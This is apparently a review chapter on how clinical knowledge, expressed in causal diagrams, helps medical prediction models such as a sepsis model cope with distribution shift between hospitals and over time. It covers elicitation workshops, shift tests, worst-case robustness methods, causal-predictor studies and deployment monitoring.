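In 2020, the frequency of 781 inputs changed significantly. Diabetes claims fell, while metformin prescriptions rose. A list of changed inputs would show these as two separate shifts. Someone who knows that metformin treats diabetes would suspect that as many people had diabetes as before, but fewer were seeing a doctor about it.

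## Turning clinical knowledge into a set of plausible shifts

Someone who knows that metformin treats diabetes can explain a shift after it has happened, but that knowledge would be more useful before a hospital starts using a model. Jeong and colleagues report that participants in the 2023 roundtable considered the most useful research setting to be one where the developer has data from a single source and none from the place where the model will run. Without a second sample, the developer can't run a two-sample test, and can only ask people who know hospitals what might differ and test the model against their answers.

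An answer becomes a plausible shift once it is precise enough to calculate with. "They order more lactates over there" is a start, but the developer also needs to know which patients get the extra tests, what else would change as a result, and how many extra tests are credible.

### Asking clinicians

For the sepsis model, the questions might look like this:

| Question | Possible answer | Can Hospital A's data check it? |
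|---|---|---|
| Which variables help to cause sepsis, and which follow from it? | Chemotherapy raises the risk; lactate rises afterwards | Partly, because dates help, but a recorded date can be later than the event |
| Who orders a lactate test, and why? | Nurses do, if a patient seems confused | Only for reasons that someone writes down |
| What do other hospitals do differently? | Some test everyone with a fever | No |
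| What is about to change here? | A new analyser arrives in March | No |
| How large a change is credible? | Testing could double, but not rise tenfold | Only by comparison with past changes |

Clinicians may need prompting, and Butler and colleagues offer three broad groups of causes to go through. Population shifts change who the patients are, as when a model built on hospital admissions is used in a family doctor's practice. Shifts in exposure, selection and observation change how institutions admit, treat and record people. Two nurses, for instance, can score the same patient differently on the Glasgow coma scale, a measure of consciousness. Definition shifts change what a term means. For example, before COVID-19 got its own diagnosis code in April 2020, hospitals recorded it as pneumonia or respiratory distress. The practical causes that Finlayson and colleagues list would also make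 good prompts.

Published procedures exist for the first two questions, because epidemiologists need the same information to estimate the effects of treatments. Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, describe a workshop on online consultations with family doctors in England. It lasted two and a half hours and brought together 20 people, including patients, a nurse, a pharmacist and health-service managers. The procedure has four phases:

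1. **Brainstorming.** Participants agree on what the intervention is, then list its likely outcomes and the factors that decide who receives it.
2. **Refinement.** They choose one outcome and start from a diagram in which every variable is connected. They then go through the arrows and ask which ones they can confidently remove.
3. **Exposition.** The researchers show them a second diagram, based on published studies, and ask for corrections.
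4. **Reconciliation.** The researchers merge the diagrams and send the result back for approval.

Removing arrows is the most important part, because leaving an arrow out assumes there is no effect, while keeping it only allows for one, which could be tiny. Workshop participants didn't get that far because they spent the refinement phase looking for common causes of the intervention and the outcome, so the researchers finished the arrows themselves and asked for comments by email. They also handled the exposition phase by email.

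One group's final diagram had 15 common causes to adjust for. Seven came from both the participants and the literature search, six only from the researchers, and two only from the participants. Those two were how well patients speak English and how comfortable they are with computers. It seems sensible to use both experts and published studies, since each missed some causes.

Other teams have drawn diagrams of diseases in similar ways. For *Central venous catheter infections*, which is close to the sepsis example because it concerns bloodstream infections, researchers drew a first diagram from published work. They revised it through interviews of about 45 minutes with doctors and nurses in Australia, Japan and France, followed by an online workshop. For *Urinary tract infections in children*, specialists from six fields found many of the arrows uncontroversial, so the team used moderated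 discussion instead of a full Delphi process, in which experts answer separately over several rounds. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* reviews the guidance on drawing such diagrams, including how to obtain the knowledge they require.

There seems to be no published procedure for the last three questions, which are specific to distribution shift. Roundtable participants had asked clinicians about likely shifts, but informally. *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks* comes closer to addressing the question of size, because its diagrams include indicative probabilities as well as arrows. But the probabilities describe how the disease works, not how one hospital might differ from another. Many of the clinicians also had little direct experience of treating COVID-19, since Australia had few cases at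 the time. The same problem would arise with any shift that is new to the people asked about it.

### A causal diagram for the sepsis model

The clinicians' answers can go into a causal diagram. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, use an example with four variables that fits the sepsis model well:

- A is the patient's age. (For sepsis, it could also cover long-term illness.)
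- Y is whether the patient has sepsis.
- O is whether staff order a lactate test.
- L is the lactate result, which exists only if they do.

Older patients get sepsis more often, so an arrow runs from A to Y. Staff order a test partly because of the patient's age and partly because of signs of sepsis, so arrows run from A and Y to O. The result depends on all three other variables, so each of them has an arrow to L. The diagram splits the data into four mechanisms:

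$$P(A,Y,O,L)=P(A)\,P(Y\mid A)\,P(O\mid A,Y)\,P(L\mid A,Y,O)$$

By the rules of probability, this equation holds for any four variables in any order, so no data could contradict it. The clinician adds the claim that each factor is a separate process, which can change while the others stay the same. Thams and colleagues show why the order matters by considering a different split that contains P(O|Y), the rate of testing among sick patients and among healthy patients, with all ages pooled. If only that factor changed, the calculation would imply that patients' ages had changed too, which a new testing policy cannot cause.

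Butler and colleagues mark possible changes by adding a square to the diagram for the hospital or period, with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism may differ there. If Hospital B differs from A only in its testing habits, the square has a single arrow, to O. Bayes' rule then shows what happens to the risk given the full record:

$$P(Y\mid A,O,L)\propto P(Y\mid A)\,P(O\mid A,Y)\,P(L\mid A,Y,O)$$

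P(A) does not appear on the right-hand side, so a different mix of ages leaves this risk unchanged. A change in any of the other three mechanisms will generally alter it. To find a risk that stays fixed, we can remove inputs until the formula no longer contains the changed mechanism.

| Clinician's statement | Mechanism that changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| "B takes more patients from nursing homes" | P(A) | P(Y\|A,O,L), the risk given the full record |
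| "An infection is spreading on B's wards" | P(Y\|A) | P(O,L\|A,Y), how staff test septic and other patients, and what they find |
| "B tests everyone with a fever" | P(O\|A,Y) | P(Y\|A), the risk given age alone |
| "B has a new analyser" | P(L\|A,Y,O) | P(Y\|A,O), the risk given age and the test order |

The third row has a high price, because a model that uses only age throws away everything doctors learn from lactate. Thams and colleagues call such models overly conservative when the shift is limited in size. (Whether models built on stable variables do better in practice is a question for the next section.)

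The diagram also implies that a change in test ordering will not affect the results of tested patients of the same age and sepsis status. An analyst with data from both hospitals could check this, but it may not hold if staff decide whom to test using something the diagram leaves out. Suppose half of all septic patients are severely ill, and 90% of these have a high lactate, compared with 50% of the others. Staff at A test all the severe cases and 60% of the milder ones, while staff at B test everyone. Among septic patients, 75% of the recorded results are then high at A, compared with 70% at B. An analyst who trusted the diagram might wrongly attribute this difference to the analyser, because the diagram has no variable for severity.

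Two of Butler and colleagues' worked examples show how a diagram can help identify an unreliable input before anyone has data from the second site. In one, a model uses a blood marker and a prescription for donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease, to predict whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. Some clinics prescribe donepezil only when symptoms are advanced, while others prescribe it at the first signs. A model trained on data from the first kind of clinic would link the prescription to imminent severe dementia, which would be wrong at the second kind. Butler and colleagues therefore drop the prescription and keep the marker, unless data from the new clinic are available to correct for its prescribing policy. They accept that keeping both inputs may be better if the loss of accuracy would be small.

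The other example concerns heart failure and severe asthma, two conditions assumed to be unrelated in the general population. A specialist hospital admits only people who are very ill. A patient there without asthma must have had some other reason for admission, such as worse heart failure, so asthma seems to protect against heart failure. This false association has a different strength at a community hospital that admits milder cases. Weighting each patient by one divided by their probability of admission can correct for it, but that requires data on people the hospital did not admit. The alternative is to rely on a clinician's judgement that the two conditions are unrelated.

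For scans, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, separate the image X from the patient's real anatomy Z, which nobody observes directly. If Y is the diagnosis, a new scanner changes P(X|Z), and a change in how the disease affects the body changes P(Z|Y). Either can change P(X|Y), so images and diagnoses alone aren't enough to tell which one happened, but a radiographer would know about a new scanner.

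Castro and colleagues recommend six steps, starting with who collected and labelled the dataset and how, and ending with drawing the full diagram. In one of their examples, researchers collect prostate scans on a high-resolution machine, mostly from younger men, for a model that hospitals will use with ordinary machines. The model could wrongly learn that image quality predicts cancer. This risk would be easier to see from how the researchers recruited patients and which machine they used than from the scans themselves.

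### Checking the diagram against data

Once some data from the new hospital exist, an analyst can test which mechanisms have changed. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, do this for one variable at a time. Call the variable U, and its parents the variables with arrows into it. The null hypothesis is that U depends on its parents in the same way at both hospitals:

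$$H_0: P(U\mid \text{parents},\,A)=P(U\mid \text{parents},\,B)$$

(A and B are the hospitals here.) The test works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to predict the hospital from the parents alone.
2. Use its output to weight the patients so that the parents have the same distribution at both hospitals.
3. Compare the weighted average of U at the two hospitals.
4. Repeat on many random resamples of the patients to find out whether the difference could be chance.

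The weighting separates a changed mechanism from the effect of a change elsewhere. Suppose staff at both hospitals test 80% of septic patients and 10% of the others, but 20% of A's patients have sepsis and 30% of B's. Overall, A tests 24% of its patients and B tests 31%, only because sepsis is more common at B. If we count each septic patient at B 0.67 times and each of the others 1.14 times, the sepsis rates match and B's testing rate falls to 24%. The square in the diagram therefore needs an arrow to sepsis but not to test ordering.

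Schrouff and colleagues asked why a model's accuracy gaps between patient groups can change when it moves to a new setting. They applied the test to two medical problems.

| | Skin conditions | Long stays in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose among 26 conditions and "other" from photographs | Predict a stay of more than three days from the first 24 hours |
| Training setting | Remote dermatology service in two US states | General intensive-care units at a Boston hospital |
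| New setting | 1,843 cases from Colombia | 10,442 patients in the same hospital's cardiac units |
| Accuracy gap that widened | Between age groups: 1.05 points, then 12.86 | Between the sexes: 1 point, then 2.7 |
| Direct change detected | Age, 3 of the 27 labels, the images | Age, sex, 5 of 30 other illnesses, treatments |
| No direct change detected | Sex | Laboratory results and vital signs, length of stay |

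Neither is purely a covariate shift or a label shift. In the skin data, the change in the images may partly reflect how people took them. Among women over 65 with a particular common benign growth, the median number of photographs per case was three in the US data and five in the Colombian data, although the Colombian group had only 18 cases. Someone at either clinic could probably explain the difference.

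Schrouff and colleagues say the intensive-care result isn't clinically surprising, because patients go to a cardiac unit for a different reason, and the reason for admission influences almost everything else. They did not observe that reason, so their diagram did not include it. The test can flag the mechanisms that changed, but a person has to recognise that heart disease connects them.

An analyst who relied on the training data alone could also make things worse. When Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the predictions to equalise errors between age groups, the accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units but rose from about 7 points to 11.4 in the cardiac units.

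When Schrouff and colleagues compared random halves of the same data, the test had a false-positive rate of about 5%, and it found a shift they had deliberately created. But as with two-sample tests, failing to detect a change is weak evidence that there is none, because the test may have had too few patients and it compares only averages. They say it should be used to flag possible problems, not to certify that a variable is safe to use. The test also needs labels from the new hospital and assumes that the direction of every arrow is correct.

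Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, examine a check that requires much less data. They consider a model that diagnoses a heart condition Y from an electrocardiogram X, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. V is a further fact about the patient, such as age, that affects the recording. They ask whether the model should also receive V, and the answer depends on how V relates to the disease:

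- **V helps to cause Y.** Age raises the risk of heart disease. If the new hospital has older patients but P(Y|V) and P(X|Y,V) stay fixed, then P(Y|X,V) stays fixed too. P(Y|X) generally does not, because it averages over the ages of the patients. The model should therefore receive V.
- **V and Y only share a cause.** If the link between them changes from place to place while P(Y) stays fixed, neither P(Y|X) nor P(Y|X,V) is reliable, and adding V can do harm.

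In one of their simulations of the causal case, 40% of the training patients had V = 1. When that share rose above 80%, a model without V did worse than random guessing, while a model with V still performed as well as possible. In another simulation, V made almost no difference.

To find out which case applies, Blaas and colleagues count how many patients in each age band have the disease in the old and new data. They demonstrated this on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 electrocardiograms. They raised the share of recordings from people over 74 from 25% to as much as 90%, and found that the rates of four abnormal diagnoses stayed roughly constant within each age band. Adding age to the model then helped slightly for some diagnoses and did not lower its AUROC.

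The check was almost certain to pass here because Blaas and colleagues created the shift by selecting recordings by age, which leaves the disease rate within each age band unchanged apart from chance. The study shows how to carry out the check, but not how often data from real hospitals would pass it. Counting diagnoses by age also can't detect a change in P(X|Y,V), which would occur if the new hospital had different recording equipment.

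Blaas and colleagues argue that medical knowledge can take the place of data from the new site when none are available. For example, we might know that people of a given age have the same probability of a heart condition in two countries. This is a strong assumption, since countries differ in smoking, diet and treatment. Even within one city, a specialist heart hospital will see more heart disease at every age than a general one. A table of diagnoses by age is far easier to share than thousands of recordings, so a developer could often ask the new site for one before relying on anyone's judgement.

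### Testing the model against a shift of limited size

Suppose the clinicians agree that test ordering is the mechanism most likely to change. Thams and colleagues show how to work out, from Hospital A's data alone, how much harm such a change could do.

| Step | What the data supply | What rests on the clinician's word |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a mechanism | Whether ordering has changed in the past | That ordering may change while the rest stays fixed |
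| Estimate it as it is now | The ordering rate for each kind of patient | That the record contains whatever staff react to |
| Set a bound on the change | Differences already seen between hospitals or years | How far the next change might go |
| Estimate the model's loss after a change | The model's errors on A's patients | Nothing further |
| Find the worst change within the bound | Nothing further, since this is a calculation | Whether the result is believable |

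The shift acts on the log-odds of ordering, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a rate p. Write η(A,Y) for the current log-odds among patients of a given age and sepsis status, and σ for the function that turns log-odds back into a rate. The shifted rate is:

$$P_\delta(O=1\mid A,Y)=\sigma\big(\eta(A,Y)+\delta\big)$$

For a group in which staff test 30% of patients, the odds are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 and the log-odds are −0.85. Adding δ = 1 raises the log-odds to 0.15, a rate of 54%. The same δ moves a rate of 10% to 23% and a rate of 80% to 92%. A single value of δ can therefore represent more testing everywhere without pushing any rate above 100%. A change in how selectively staff test can be represented with separate values for septic patients and the rest.

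Some limit on δ is essential. Without one, the worst case in Thams and colleagues' example is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, which tells the developer nothing useful. With a limit λ, the aim is to find the highest average loss ℓ that any allowed shift can cause:

$$\sup_{|\delta|\le\lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]$$

One way to estimate the loss for a given δ is to reweight A's patients, as in case-mix adjustment. In the group with a 30% testing rate and δ = 1, each tested patient counts 0.54/0.30 = 1.8 times and each untested patient 0.46/0.70 = 0.66 times. For large shifts, a few patients can end up with enormous weights, which makes the estimate unstable. Searching through many possible shifts in this way is also slow. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss by a quadratic curve around the current situation:

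$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}[\ell]+g\,\delta+\tfrac12 h\,\delta^2$$

$$g=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,\,O\mid A,Y)\big],\qquad h=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}\big(\ell,\,(O-p)^2\mid A,Y\big)\big]$$

Here p is the current ordering rate for that kind of patient. The slope g compares tested and untested patients of the same age and sepsis status. If the model does better on the tested patients, g is negative and a little more testing reduces the loss. The term h describes how this effect changes as the shift grows. Both g and h can be estimated from A's data alone, and finding the worst shift then takes a fraction of a second, even when many mechanisms change at once.

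Thams and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated disease that affects half of all patients. Staff test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy, and a model predicts the disease from whether a test was ordered and its result. The losses below follow from this set-up and are measured as cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. A model that gave everyone a 50% risk would score 0.69.

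| δ | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Actual loss | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 5% | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 50% | 12% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| +1 | 88% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| +2 | 95% | 73% | 0.60 | 0.65 |

When shifts are limited to size 2, the worst case is a large cut in testing, which makes the model no better than a coin toss. The approximation correctly identifies this shift as the worst but overstates the harm. It is much more accurate for shifts of size 1. A small increase in testing, of about 0.5, slightly improves the model.

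If testing rates for sick and healthy patients can change separately, a simple limit on the total size of the shift may allow absurd cases. For example, lowering the log-odds of testing by 1.4 for the sick and raising them by 1.4 for the healthy is a shift of size 2 (the square root of 1.4² + 1.4²). Staff would then test 40% of sick patients and 60% of healthy ones, which a clinician would reject as implausible, and the loss would rise to about 0.84. Thams and colleagues' method allows larger shifts in some directions than in others, so the developer can limit how far the two rates move in opposite directions and repeat the evaluation. Asking clinicians to review the resulting shifts seems a better use of their time than asking them for a value of δ, which few would have an intuition for.

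Data from real hospitals can also provide a value for the limit. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) studied sepsis models at two hospitals in one health network, with similar patients and similar rates of sepsis. Staff ordered a laboratory test for 11% of patients at one and 23% at the other, a difference of about 0.9 in log-odds. Hospitals with less in common could easily differ by more, so a limit of 1 would probably be too tight for a model meant for wide use.

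Subbaswamy and colleagues limit the shift in another way. The user specifies which variables must keep their distribution (demographics and sepsis, in this study), which may change (test ordering), and what proportion of patients to select. The method then finds the subset of that size on which the model performs worst. When it selected 39% of the first hospital's patients, their testing rate was 23%, the same as at the second hospital. The model was also about as accurate on these patients as it was at the second hospital.

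This result is encouraging because it compares a predicted worst case with what happened at a real hospital, but it covers only one pair of hospitals, and accuracy is not very informative when only 2.1% of patients have sepsis. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that doubling the testing rate does little harm to the model's performance, and that the model would do worst at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively.

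A proportion of patients is harder to discuss with clinicians than a testing rate. In a simulation by Thams and colleagues, any proportion below 27% leads to an absurd scenario in which the hospital tests all the healthy patients and none of the sick, which nobody choosing "the worst 20%" would expect.

When several mechanisms can change at once, the search can find combinations that a person might not think of. Thams and colleagues tried it on a model that classified gender in computer-generated faces, with 31 separate parameters for attributes such as baldness and lipstick. The worst shifts it found within a size limit of 2 reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In one example, none of 400 random shifts of the same size reduced accuracy as much. A search based on reweighting found milder shifts, which left accuracy at 88.9%. The result is easy to read because it lists changed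 probabilities, such as an increase in baldness among older women from 5% to 11%. A hospital could take a list like that directly back to its clinicians.

Both methods work only within the range of the data. If staff at Hospital A never test a certain kind of patient, no δ will show how the model would handle those patients' results. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that data from an emergency department can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department. δ also can't represent a hospital that tests everyone, because no finite value raises a 30% testing rate to 100%.

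The method of Thams and colleagues can change how often an attribute occurs, but not how a scanner renders it in an image. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) addresses this with counterfactual images, which show how an X-ray might have looked if, for example, it had come from another scanner. For two groups of scanners, the predicted changes in performance closely matched the real results, and did so better than predictions from classical stress tests. For female patients, none of the methods matched the real results consistently. A scanner's style is presumably easier to imitate than all the differences between male and female patients.

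Thams and colleagues warn that a worst-case figure can create false confidence if the listed shifts leave out an important one. Butler and colleagues add that some causes, such as professional norms or how a hospital allocates its resources, may be impossible to describe mathematically. A sepsis team that ran this test on its ordering habits in 2019 might have correctly found that its model would still work if clinicians ordered twice as many lactate tests. That result would have been of little help in April 2020, when the hospital filled with patients who had a disease the team had not thought to include in its diagram.

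## How far clinical knowledge has improved models and monitoring

A sepsis team that left COVID-19 out of its diagram might still have done better than a team with no diagram. To measure how much clinical knowledge helps, researchers have to build one model with it and one without it, then compare how well they perform when the data change.

### Grouping records by what they measure

*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) uses data from 21,877 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. The public version of the data hides the real dates, but the researchers got permission to see the year of each stay. The year matters because the hospital replaced its record software in 2008, and the new software used different codes for the same measurements. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. As a result, the columns that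 older models relied on were empty in the new records.

Nestor and colleagues took 181 measurements from each patient's first 24 hours and prepared them in four ways:

- **Raw items**, one column per code.
- **Statistical compression** of those columns into 68 combinations.
- **Automatic groups**, which software formed by matching the items' names to a standard medical vocabulary.
- **Clinical groups**, for which they used expert knowledge to sort the items into 68 categories, convert the units and average the values. Three kinds of glucose test, for instance, became one category.

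For each year from 2003, they trained four types of model on all the earlier years and tested them on that year's patients. These are the results for predicting death in intensive care (LSTM and GRU-D are neural networks for time series):

| Model | Average AUROC, raw | Average AUROC, clinical groups | Largest fall, raw | Largest fall, clinical groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
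| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The clinical groups helped every model. Statistical compression did worse than the raw items. The automatic groups helped only logistic regression and GRU-D, and only to some extent. Most of the models on raw items didn't recover quickly after 2008, even though their training data soon included records from the new software.

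The usual test, which shuffles the years together, would have hidden much of this. In Nestor and colleagues' study, the random forest on raw items had an AUROC of 0.82 with shuffled years but averaged 0.76 when tested year by year. With clinical groups, the figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

This is good evidence for a fairly narrow claim, that grouping codes with the same meaning helps when only the codes have changed. Matching two codes for heart rate requires no medical training, although deciding that a finger-prick glucose and a laboratory glucose can share a column takes more judgement. Grouping could do harm when the measurement itself changes. Putting the old and new troponin tests from Bonn into one column would have made the data look continuous even though the meaning of the values had changed.

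The groups also fit only one hospital's database. Nestor and colleagues say other record systems would need new groups, made with clinical experts, though they expected further research to automate some of that work. Current language models could probably draft the groups quickly, but someone would still have to check them.

General-purpose robustness methods need no such list. They train a model on data from several settings, such as different years, so that it relies on patterns that hold in all of them. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) tested five of these methods on later intensive-care records from the same hospital. An ordinary model trained on patients from 2008–2010 had an AUROC for sepsis that fell by 0.090 by 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, that meant about one more missed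 case.

Guo and colleagues then trained models on patients from 2008–2016 and tested them on patients from 2017–2019. The AUROCs of the robustness methods differed from those of ordinary training by between −0.003 and 0.050. Some methods did significantly better and others significantly worse, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the methods failed to make the models more robust. Newer training data had a clearer effect. Adding patients from 2011–2016 to those from 2008–2010 raised the ordinary model's AUROC by up to 0.049, and a model trained on patients from 2017–2019 scored up to 0.071 higher than the one trained on 2008–2016.

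The two studies addressed different problems, so comparing their results does not show that clinical knowledge works better than general-purpose methods. All of Guo and colleagues' records came from the newer software, so the change of codes did not affect them. Nestor and colleagues knew the cause of their shift and used a remedy designed for it, while general-purpose methods are meant for shifts whose cause nobody has identified.

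### Diagnosis from textbook findings

*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, by Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), is the most direct attempt to build medical knowledge into image models. They first passed images through untrained neural networks with random weights and trained a simple classifier on the output. On everyday photographs, the output of one standard network worked 14.7% better than raw pixels, but on X-rays and pictures of skin, raw pixels worked better. The design of these networks seems to contain assumptions that suit photographs but not medical images.

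Their remedy, KnoBo, forces a model to reach its diagnosis through findings that a doctor would recognise:

1. The program searches medical textbooks or PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for the name of the disease.
2. A language model reads the results and proposes yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows ground-glass opacity (a hazy area in the lung). The new questions become search terms, and this repeats until the list is long enough.
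3. A language model answers each question for a separate collection of images by reading the reports that came with them. These answers train one small classifier per question.
4. The diagnosis is a weighted sum of the classifiers' outputs. A language model also states whether each finding should count for or against the disease, and training penalises weights that disagree.

The penalty in the last step is the average distance between the weights W, squeezed into the range −1 to 1, and the expected signs:

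$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}=\frac{1}{N\,N_C}\,\big\lVert \tanh(W)-W_{\text{prior}}\big\rVert_1$$

Here N is the number of possible diagnoses, N_C is the number of questions, and every entry of W_prior is +1 or −1.

Yang and colleagues built ten tests that paired a misleading clue with the diagnosis in the training images and reversed the pairing in the test images. In one, all the training X-rays with the disease came from one hospital's collection and all those without it came from another's. Other tests used race, sex, age or the patient's position as the clue. Ordinary image models did more than 63% worse on the reversed images than on images like those in training. On the reversed images, KnoBo outperformed them by 41.8% for X-rays and 22.9% for skin images, and it lost little on images that resembled the training data.

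Those are large gains, but the tests are extreme. A model that recognised only the hospital would be right every time in training and wrong every time in the test. If instead 60% of patients with the disease and 40% of the others came from the first hospital, predicting the disease from the hospital alone would be right 60% of the time in training and 40% of the time if those proportions were reversed in the test. Training would then favour this false clue much less, and a model that learned it would lose less accuracy. The results show that KnoBo resists a strong false clue, but they are weaker evidence of how much it would gain between two ordinary hospitals.

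Some of KnoBo's advantage may also come from extra data, because its classifiers for individual findings are trained on a separate dataset that lacks the artificial link. Its list of findings also excludes signals that textbooks don't describe. This helps when the signal is a patient's race or a hospital's exposure settings, because the model has no question about it and so can't use it directly. But it also means that KnoBo, like RadDiff with its medically trained models, depends on what doctors have already described.

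### Do causes make better predictors?

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested a simple rule based on causal diagrams, which is to keep the causes of the outcome as a model's inputs and drop the rest. The rule worked on none of their 16 tasks, about half of them health-related. In theory, a model that uses only the causes of diabetes, for example, should transfer well if those causes work the same way everywhere.

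They sorted the inputs for each task using published research and, for intensive care, advice from a medical practitioner. They called an input "causal" if it almost certainly influenced the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome influenced it. The wider "arguably causal" group also included inputs that plausibly influenced the outcome or might also be influenced by it, such as obesity for diabetes.

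| Task | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 18 | 14 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every input were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the original and the new setting. In 7 tasks, the models that used only causal inputs did no more than predict the most common outcome. Across the 16 tasks, the causal-input models also lost at least as much accuracy in the new setting as the models that used every input, except in predicting death in hospital, where they lost less because they predicted the same outcome for everyone.

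For five tasks, Nastl and Hardt also identified inputs that the outcome affects, such as high blood pressure in people with diabetes. For all five, adding these to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new setting. Special-purpose causal training methods did no better than ordinary training on the arguably causal inputs in any of the eight tasks where they could run. Nastl and Hardt also tried leaving out or adding single inputs, and drew 500 random subsets per task. None of these selections beat using every input, except in a task about school exercises.

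#### Which inputs counted as causes

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that many of the supposed causes did not have a stable relation to the outcome. In the three tasks with the largest gaps, which concern income, public health insurance and voting, many of the inputs labelled causal had some of the largest changes in this relation, while it hardly changed for many other inputs. They argue that either the labels were wrong or hidden confounders affected the relation.

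Their simulation shows when the rule would succeed. The outcome depends on one causal input x and several others, r:

$$y = a\,x + s\,b^{\top} r + \text{noise}$$

If s is still 1 in the new setting, as it was in training, the model that uses every input predicts better than the one that uses only x. The model with only x predicts better if s becomes −1, because the other inputs are then misleading.

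This explains the result but doesn't solve the problem with the rule. A developer usually has no data from the new hospital, and so can't check which inputs are stable before choosing them. Expert judgement was supposed to replace that check, but in these three tasks the inputs chosen that way weren't stable. None of the three is a clinical prediction task, though, so the reply doesn't show that the same thing happened with sepsis.

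The five causal inputs for predicting death in hospital appear to be age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. No intensive-care doctor would try to predict death from those alone, without a heart rate or a blood pressure. Most signs of an illness are its effects, so a rule that drops effects will do badly at diagnosis wherever it is used. The wider group of inputs is a fairer test of clinical judgement, and it did much better than the causal inputs. Its loss of accuracy in the new setting was indistinguishable from that of the full set in 15 of the 16 tasks, but it didn't beat the full set.

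#### Which shifts the study tested

The new settings were groups of people who differed by race for diabetes, by body-mass index for high blood pressure, and by type of insurance for death in hospital. These differences are real, but the clinicians' statements in the previous section describe another kind, such as a hospital that starts testing everyone with a fever. Nastl and Hardt accept that predicting from causes should work best only when the shift is strong, and their own simulations show the same. They name two medical cases where causal reasoning might help: the change of software that Nestor and colleagues studied, and a model of death from pneumonia in which asthma seemed to protect patients, because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. They leave it to supporters of causal methods to produce real datasets where those methods perform better.

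Theory has since become more precise about when causal knowledge helps. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, consider a developer who has plenty of data from Hospital A and a few labelled patients from B. Clinicians can't say for certain which inputs are stable, but they can narrow the choice to a few candidate sets. In one example, the task is to predict skin cancer from its causes alone or from its causes plus one symptom, which may or may not look the same in the new population. The developer trains a model on each set at A and uses B's patients to choose between them. Leaving out constants, this works if the number of patients from B is at least

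$$n_B \gtrsim \frac{\log M}{\Delta}$$

where M is the number of candidates and Δ is the gap in error at B between the best candidate and the others. If the gap halves, the developer needs twice as many patients. (Ordinary cross-validation may need four times as many.) Below that number, no method can reliably pick the better model. Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, which is why causal knowledge helps most when hospitals differ a great deal.

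The proof covers only linear models with a numerical outcome, but it suggests asking clinicians to rule out most of the possible causes, rather than to give a final list. Researchers can then use a small sample from the new hospital to determine which of the remaining causes apply.

### Monitoring seven hospitals in Toronto

Hospitals can also use clinical knowledge to decide what to watch for once a model is running. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied 143,049 patients on the general wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model used 91 inputs to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

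Researchers first listed changes that might matter clinically, then checked whether a detector would flag each one. The detector runs a two-sample test on the model's predicted risks, so it works before anyone knows which patients died.

| Change specified in advance | Did the detector flag it? |
|---|---|
| Younger patients | Yes, and more strongly the younger they were |
| Sex | No |
| Admission from a nursing home or another acute hospital | Yes |
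| Academic or community hospital | In one direction: models transferred from academic to community hospitals but not the other way |
| Switch to high-sensitivity troponin at two hospitals | No |
| Change in the number of BNP tests at one hospital | Yes |
| Change in the number of D-dimer tests (used to look for blood clots) at the same hospital | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Not over the whole period, but yes in April 2020 |

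The troponin result is surprising after what happened in Bonn, but the detector monitors only the model's predicted risks. If troponin had little influence on them, the test could have changed completely without setting off an alarm. This is sensible for an alarm meant to warn of harm to one model, but its silence is not evidence that the laboratory's results still mean the same thing.

Some of the flagged changes substantially reduced performance in certain patient groups. After the change in BNP testing, the AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system and by 0.12 for those with respiratory disease. Some of these groups contained few patients, but a hospital that monitored only the overall AUROC could easily miss such drops.

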